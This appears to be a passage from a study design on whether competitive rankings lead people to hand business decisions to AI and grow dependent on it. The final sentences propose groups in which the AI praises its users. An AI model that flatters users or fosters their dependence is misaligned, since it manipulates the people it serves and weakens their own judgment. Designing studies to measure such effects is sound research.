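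To test for dependence, the researchers would remove the ranking after eight weeks and offer everyone a small payment to make their own decisions for another month. All participants would then run their businesses without AI. If the ranking had led more people to delegate, and these people refused the payment or managed worse than those who had made their own decisions, rivalry would have caused dependence on AI as well as use of it. Some groups could also have an AI that praised its users. The ranking would have less effect in those groups if praise reduced rivalry, and fewer people in them would accept the payment if praise increased dependence.
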